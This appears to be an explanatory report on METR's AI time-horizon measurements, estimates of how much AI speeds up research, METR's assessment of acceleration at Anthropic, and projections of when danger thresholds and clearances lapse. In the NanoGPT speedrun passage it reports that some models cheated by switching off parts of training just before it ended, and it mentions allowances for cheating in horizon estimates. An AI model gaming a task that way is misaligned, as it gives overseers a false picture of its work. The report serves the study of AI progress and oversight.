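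The result depends much more on whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, the real increase in code is only 4.4-fold. He gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1 after also allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code. Researchers may also be producing code of little use because it has become easy and fun to write. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

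Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that the speed of research is roughly proportional to

(speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays fixed, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would make research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast. To double the overall speed of research, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. In the example above, where a doubled horizon made the researcher 10% faster, the company's research would speed up by about 5%.

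### Timing developers with and without AI

METR has tried to measure uplift directly by randomly deciding, for each task, whether a developer may use AI. In its first trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

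The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the first half of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, which is consistent with the slowdown because people who know a project can be five to 18 times as fast as outsiders. A task that takes an outsider an hour might take one of these developers three to 12 minutes, which leaves little time to save once they have written a prompt and checked the answer.

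METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new group (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a slowdown, but METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger than these estimates.

The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, which are the tasks that would have shown the largest gains. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Timing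 became unreliable too, because some developers worked on something else while their agents ran.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The difference makes sense if people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard ten times as fast as before but learn almost nothing from it.

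Even the lower figures may be inflated. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, that implies an uplift of at least 1.7, but the trade was hypothetical.

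### Pretending to have a 200-hour horizon

*We spent 2 hours working in the future* (Kwa 2026) describes a game in which three METR staff planned their work as if they had agents with a 200-hour horizon, about 17 times that of the best models in February 2026. At an 80% success rate, the agents' horizon was 40 hours. Everyone else still had February's technology. The players acted out two working days in half-day turns, writing down what they and their agents would do each hour, and Kwa decided how well the agents did on tasks that were hard to check.

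Most thought they had worked three to five times as fast as with the real models of the time. Kwa calculated that if a horizon 17 times as long makes people three times as fast, their speed is proportional to the horizon raised to the power 0.39. Each doubling of the horizon would then make them about 31% faster. If the longer horizon instead made them five times as fast, each doubling would make them 48% faster.

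These gains are several times larger than the 10% in the earlier example, partly because the players reorganised their work. They implemented ideas as soon as they had them and left long, easily scored jobs for the night, when agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work. Their estimates deserve little weight as measurements because the players were guessing how fast they would be with tools that didn't exist. METR's first trial had shown that people can misjudge how much tools affect their speed even when they have just used them.

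The game was more informative about bottlenecks. Kwa imagined a later METR project that would take about 42 days, with agents working for only eight hours, not counting the time to run evaluations. The rest would go on experiments, collecting data from people, reviews and waiting for access to models. Making the agents ten times as fast would shorten the project by less than a day. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought agents could reduce these delays by predicting how reviewers or survey respondents would answer, so people would seek real feedback only once a draft was nearly ready.

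### Tests on a fixed task

Because developers now resist working without AI, METR has begun to compare one model with another. In a pilot described in its *Notas de investigación* on 30 November 2026, METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model.

Anthropic released the two models four months apart. At a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon would have grown about two and a half times between them, and by Kwa's rule from the game, people would work about 1.4 times as fast with the newer one. A task like this could well show a larger gain, because it suits agents. A program can measure a script's running time, and nobody has to decide whether the script is worth improving. Comparing two models on a single task can't show how much faster either one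 makes a whole research project.

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget below which an agent working alone is better value than a person. METR derived it from a similar problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. To estimate how much human work this took, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed.

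The six models' expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,300 are far below the estimated $250,000 of work that people had put into the project. The Decoder reports that the project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that most only adjusted existing settings. Some models cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it ended.

The agents in the speedrun worked alone, so these results are a poor guide to how much they would help a researcher. An agent that does poor research on its own can still be a very useful assistant. Neither its horizon nor its expenditure horizon would then measure how much it speeds up a company. METR says the most informative experiment would compare the same researchers with and without AI, but such trials have become hard to run.

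### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, makes the conversion with a mathematical model. Witkin notes that the group has called METR's benchmark the best one available. The model extends the trend in the 80% time horizon to the length at which the group would expect an AI to be an Automated Coder, able to do all of an AI company's coding without people. In the model, partly automated coding speeds up research before that point, which makes the horizon grow faster. The model combines labour with computing power to calculate research progress, much as Kwa's calculation does.

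Two of the most important numbers are judgements. One is the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, which the group has put anywhere from three to 125 years. The other is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. At a factor of 1, every doubling takes the same effort. At 0.9, each takes 10% less than the one before, and the horizon would become infinite after as much effort as ten doublings would take at today's difficulty. The group has reason to expect a factor below 1, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on its horizon, which means growth has to speed up at some point.

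The table shows how the two numbers interact. It starts from an 80% horizon of four hours, roughly that of Claude Mythos Preview, and gives the effort needed in units of one doubling at today's difficulty:

| Growth factor | Effort to reach 3 years | Effort to reach 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| 1.1 | 17.3 | 35.7 |

It hardly matters whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three years or 125 if doublings become easier, but if they become harder, the longer horizon takes twice the effort to reach. We can't determine the required horizon or the growth factor from existing horizons, which end at a few days at most and contain little information about whether the factor is slightly above or below 1. In METR's note on limitations, Kwa says that changing the growth factor alone can move the model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

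An Automated Coder would still not fully replace researchers. The group regards "research taste", the ability to choose which ideas to try, as the main remaining limit. Its forecasts include a later stage, the Superhuman AI Researcher, that can do every part of AI research. METR's suite barely tests research taste, so the group's model relies on further judgements to forecast the step between the two stages.

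The authors now expect this to happen much sooner. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Eli Lifland moved his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and Daniel Kokotajlo had thought there was only about a 4% chance that progress would accelerate as it has. They assume nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The authors say the largest influence on their new forecasts was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which measured acceleration without using a time horizon.

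### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and records of each team's code output and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and redacted most of the key evidence from the roughly 100-page report. METR could still disclose what kinds of data it had seen and which conclusions depended on redacted material, according to thezvi.

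METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The more precise estimate of 1.9 comes only from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. METR's broader range also allows for doubts about what the index means. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff didn't entirely agree with one another.

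Unreleased models affected the result. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 using only the models available to Anthropic, and METR got a higher figure by adding newer ones. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. With only the public models, someone could still have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

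METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, people who used the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

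METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person needn't speed up the whole company. Greenblatt's formula accounts for the second problem by including computing power, but with a 12-fold uplift, research would still be about four times as fast, which is twice METR's central estimate. Unless computing power limits research far more than Greenblatt assumes, the staff were probably overestimating their gains.

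Infobae reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case comparing with that period would make a return to a normal pace look like acceleration. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

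### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy treats a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress as a danger threshold if AI caused the doubling. In April 2026 the company said it was well short of this. Benzinga reported that in August the company still didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. After reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

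METR's estimates don't establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If the pace of research doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as in METR's central figures, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI made research about 1.7 times as fast. That is below the threshold. At the top of METR's range, where the pace tripled, the same calculation gives 2.1, which is above it.

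The calculation also counts only the help AI has added since October 2025. If AI had already made research 20% faster in the earlier period, the total speedup would be about 2x (1.7 × 1.2), even at METR's central estimate. Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, but a reader who used the earlier period as the baseline could reach the opposite conclusion from the same report.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In the same statement, he promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

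Kwa had pointed out in July that research can speed up greatly without meeting the threshold, because growth in computing power doesn't count towards it. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while AI raised researchers' uplift to 3.5, research would move about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a doubling.

### Acceleration without a horizon

METR compared the rate at which models improved before and after October 2025, then looked for causes. It could therefore detect the acceleration without knowing how much work Anthropic's staff delegated, how long they spent checking it, or how often agents failed. This method avoids most of the guesses needed to convert a horizon into faster research, but it detects acceleration only after it has happened. A reliable conversion from horizons could give a warning beforehand.

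The assessment might have helped to calibrate such a conversion, but METR's suite stopped giving reliable horizons above 16 hours in the spring of 2026, before Anthropic had trained the models that METR studied. An analyst can therefore say only that progress roughly doubled at a company whose best models had horizons of at least 16 hours. The true horizon could have been 20 hours or 200, which would lead to very different predictions about the effect of the next doubling of the horizon.

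The result shows that a company can get a large speed-up while its agents still depend on people. It doesn't refute METR's rule-out argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that an agent with a 20-hour horizon couldn't make research ten times as fast. But a danger threshold at twice the normal pace may correspond to a far shorter horizon than one at ten times, and a company could cross it long before anyone would call its coding fully automated.

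Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's code gives some independent support for METR's estimate. He inferred in July that research was about 1.8 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for AI's contribution. But both numbers depend on data that Anthropic chose to share, and they cover slightly different periods.

Outsiders with suitable tasks can measure a released model's horizon, but they can't measure a company's rate of internal progress. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers accelerate too. That is a plausible reason to keep the details from competitors, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement and on Anthropic's willingness to let METR back in.

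## Projecting when a threshold will be crossed

An evaluator who finds a system below a danger threshold needs to know how soon its successors will cross it. The usual method is to extend the trend in time horizons, which requires the best system's current horizon, the horizon at which the danger begins, and the time it takes for horizons to double.

### Fitting the trend

METR fits its trend only to models that had the longest measured horizon when they came out. In TH1.1, 11 of the 14 models qualify. METR plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date and finds the straight line closest to the points:

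log₂ h = a + d/D

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date in months after some fixed day, and a is the height of the line on that day. D is the doubling time, because log₂ h rises by one every D months. For example, GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. METR's line also uses the record-holding models released between these two, so a single odd result affects it less.

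METR published most of the estimates below with TH1.1 in January 2026. The first comes from Kwa and colleagues and the last from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Task suite and models | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TH1, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 5.5 to 7.9 months |
| TH1, 2019 to late 2025 | 6.4 months | 5.3 to 7.3 months |
| TH1, since 2023 | 5.4 months | 4.2 to 6.9 months |
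| TH1.1, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 3.5 to 5.3 months |
| TH1, since 2024 | 3.6 months | none given |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 2.9 months | none given |
| TH1.1 and TH2 together | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 months |

### Faster progress or different tasks

Some of the change comes from faster progress. On TH1 alone, the doubling time falls from 6.4 months to 3.6 if the trend line starts in 2024 instead of 2019. The tasks are the same, so later models must have improved faster on them. Switching to TH1.1 then shortens the doubling time to 2.9 months. In doublings per year, growth rises from 1.9 to 3.4 with the later start and to 4.1 with the switch, so the switch accounts for about a third of the increase. If the trend line starts in 2023, however, the switch accounts for more than 60% of a smaller increase.

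The fall in the estimated doubling time from 5.4 months to 4.3 with the new suite is probably not just chance, even though the intervals overlap. METR's intervals describe how much an estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1 and TH1.1 share most of their tasks, so chance should produce a smaller difference between them.

The November estimate combines two suites, and the human times for TH2's longest tasks are estimates. Suppose those estimates were twice the true times, and that this doubled the newest model's measured horizon but didn't affect the older models' horizons. A trend that appeared to cover eight doublings would then have covered seven, and the doubling time would be about 4.1 months instead of 3.6.

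The November estimate is shorter than the 4.3 months for models since 2023 but longer than the 2.9 months for models since 2024, and its interval includes both. It supports the view that growth has been fast since 2024. It isn't evidence of a further speed-up in 2026, but it doesn't rule one out, because the interval is too wide to exclude a doubling of the pace and Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

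Evidence from other tests is mixed. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, where it had too little early data to detect a speed-up reliably. Marcus points out that Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed far ahead on METR's chart, was close to the existing trend on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index.

### From a horizon to a date

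If the trend continues, the time until systems reach a threshold is

months = D × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026. A working month, 167 hours, is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a system would reach a working month about 12 months later, in April 2027. The ends of the confidence interval for the doubling time, 2.1 and 4.9 months, give November 2026 and September 2027.

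The original research's main projection was that systems would reach the milestone in 2030, according to METR's note on limitations. Even if time horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months after Claude Mythos Preview, systems would reach it in the spring of 2028.

One news report offers a rough check on the newer projection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If this means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the fastest projection was too fast, and in November 2026 a working month was still two doublings away, which would take between four and ten months.

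The current horizon and the threshold are both uncertain, and an error in either can move the date a long way. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings:

| Current horizon and threshold | Months at 2.1 per doubling | Months at 3.6 | Months at 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours and 167 hours | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Current horizon three times shorter | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Current horizon three times longer | 4 | 6 | 9 |
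| Threshold three times lower | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Threshold three times higher | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Shorter current horizon and higher threshold | 14 | 24 | 32 |
| Longer current horizon and lower threshold | under 1 | under 1 | 1 |

Errors of this size are plausible. The top of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview is more than six times the bottom, and nobody has measured the horizon that any of the main threat models requires. But for a distant threshold, an error in the doubling time matters more. At 3.6 months per doubling, a threefold error in the threshold moves the date by about six months, however far away the threshold is. If the threshold is ten doublings away, changing the doubling time from 2.1 to 4.9 months moves the date by 28 months.

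A constant gap between tests and real work lowers the trend line but doesn't change its slope. If horizons on real work are always g times shorter than on tests, systems reach the threshold D × log₂ g months later, where D is the doubling time in months. For Naam's 33-fold gap, the delay is about 18 months at the most recent doubling time.

A growing gap also makes the line less steep. If the gap doubles every G months, the doubling time at work, W, is given by

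1/W = 1/D − 1/G

If D is 3.6 months and the gap doubles every year, horizons at work double every 5.1 months. That is close to the rate implied by OpenAI's success rates, which gave a rough 50% horizon of two hours 13 minutes in October 2026. With a doubling time of 5.1 months, OpenAI's agents would reach a horizon of one working month in mid-2029. If the gap stayed constant, the doubling time would be 3.6 months and they would get there in late summer 2028. Two months of data are a weak basis for either date, but the projection depends heavily on whether Naam is right that the gap is growing.

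### Whether growth must become faster than exponential

A system that could match people on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if someone eventually builds such a system, growth must become faster than exponential at some point before then. In METR's note on limitations, Kwa calls this a good argument.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the doubling difficulty growth factor, r, sets how sharp the speed-up is. If research effort stays constant, n doublings take

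D × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (r = 0.9) and the first takes 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings take only 36 months in total. The value of r affects distant thresholds much more than near ones. Going from 16 hours to a working month takes 11 months if r is 0.9, 12 if it is 1, and 14 if it is 1.1. Reaching 125 working years, the longest horizon the group has considered necessary for an Automated Coder, takes 28, 50 or 100 months for the same values of r. This is why changing r alone can move the group's date for that system from 2028 to 2050.

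In a February 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gives another reason to expect a speed-up. People can rarely split an hour of debugging among themselves, but they can split a month-long project, and they nearly always split one that takes years. Very long tasks may therefore be collections of shorter ones. If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to complete a project of any size, with some agents planning and others doing the pieces.

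Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested that the time a large team needs for a task may be a better measure of its difficulty than the time one person needs. The two have been similar on METR's suite, whose tasks mostly take less than 20 hours, but they could soon diverge. Suppose a project would take a team 40 hours and one person 160. If an AI system progresses from tasks that take 20 hours by either measure to this project, its horizon doubles once in team time and three times in one person's time.

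Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a team benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project so neatly that nobody needs to understand the whole might be a two-month task. The argument from an infinite horizon can't be used to predict when the speed-up will start, because growth could continue at the present rate, or slow down for years, before it accelerates. Some of the recent growth may also be temporary. Developers have been using much more computing power for reinforcement learning, and they can't keep increasing its share once it uses most of what they have.

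AI could also make growth faster than exponential by speeding up its own development, and METR's findings at Anthropic are the best evidence that this has begun. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. If they are right, progress would slow when spending does, whereas acceleration caused by AI could reinforce itself.

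### How past forecasts turned out

The trend that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025, with time horizons doubling every seven months, proved too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, so at that rate the best system would have reached about four hours by April 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

People who expected a sharp acceleration in 2025 were too early. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research recalls having seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached two hours 17 minutes that month. Greenblatt concluded that horizons were growing about 50% faster than they had historically, without any very large jumps. Six months after GPT-5, the best measured system passed eight hours.

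*AI 2027* used a faster-than-exponential curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When tdo posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter called it strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model that year would do eight times as well. No model did, and the year ended with Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes. But by Naam's figure, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours the following April. The forecast for the end of 2025 was therefore about nine times too high, but only about four months early. METR changed its task suite between the two measurements.

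Forecasts for 2026 mostly erred in the other direction. On 14 January, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by year-end. She chose a higher figure because growth might have sped up. She put a 20% chance on a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance on one above about 40 hours.

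The next month, METR published a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. If the November figure of about a working week is right, her January median was too low, and the measured models were still well short of her February guess. Her original range of 15 to 40 hours now looks too narrow, because it covered only 1.4 doublings, or five months of progress at the latest rate.

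Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were also too low. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below what METR later found at Anthropic. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project calculates that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario (thezvi reproduces his post in *Quickly, There's No Time*). Informed forecasters have therefore been several months too early in one year and too late in the next. This record does not support forecasts that give a single month as the date for a threshold.

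### How long a clearance lasts

A clearance is a finding that a developer's systems are below a danger threshold. It holds until the developer has a system that crosses the threshold, which may happen long before the public sees that system.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on a limit of 20 hours and gave a clearance of six months. The model's standard horizon was two hours 42 minutes, which is 2.9 doublings below the limit. The horizon would reach the limit in 20 months at the original doubling time, or in ten months if it doubled every 3.6 months. With METR's allowances for faulty tasks and cheating, the horizon was five hours 15 minutes, and the remaining 1.9 doublings would take seven months at the faster rate. Subtracting the 60 days that METR allowed for an earlier internal model leaves five months, so the clearance would have been a month too long.

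A clearance should also be based on the highest plausible horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was estimated at 16 hours, with an interval extending up to 55 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would reach a working month in 12 months starting from 16 hours, but in less than six starting from 55. A saturated task suite raises the top of the interval, so it shortens clearances even if the model is no stronger.

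Unreleased models further shorten the time a clearance stays valid. If a company's best internal model is four months ahead of its public one, a clearance based on the public model holds for four months less. Outsiders may also overestimate the doubling time because the public models they measure don't reflect the latest acceleration.

The time evaluators take also matters, because horizons keep growing in the meantime. At the latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon would grow 1.6-fold during the 11 weeks METR spent at Anthropic. METR's measurements of public models may also appear some time after release, according to its results page. At the same rate, the horizon given in an annual report would be out of date by a factor of ten when the next edition came out. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they had to update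 the International AI Safety Report early, citing the rise in the best systems' horizons from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

A company can have little time to prepare before it crosses a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was below its threshold for AI-driven research, but by November that statement was in dispute. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development by the time it crossed. If a company starts such work only when an evaluator reports a crossing, the safeguards may not be ready in time.

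METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed assessing whole companies periodically, with extrapolation as part of the evidence. The longer the gap between assessments, the further the measured horizon must be below the threshold for a company to be cleared until the next one. Over six months, horizons would grow about threefold if they doubled every 3.6 months, and sevenfold if they doubled every 2.1 months. If the true horizon could also be twice the measured one, the threshold would have to be at least six times the measured horizon at the slower rate and 14 times at the faster rate. For a threshold of 40 hours, the roughest of METR's published guesses, a company could be cleared for six months only while its best internal system measured below about six hours 40 minutes at the slower rate, or two hours 50 minutes at the faster rate.
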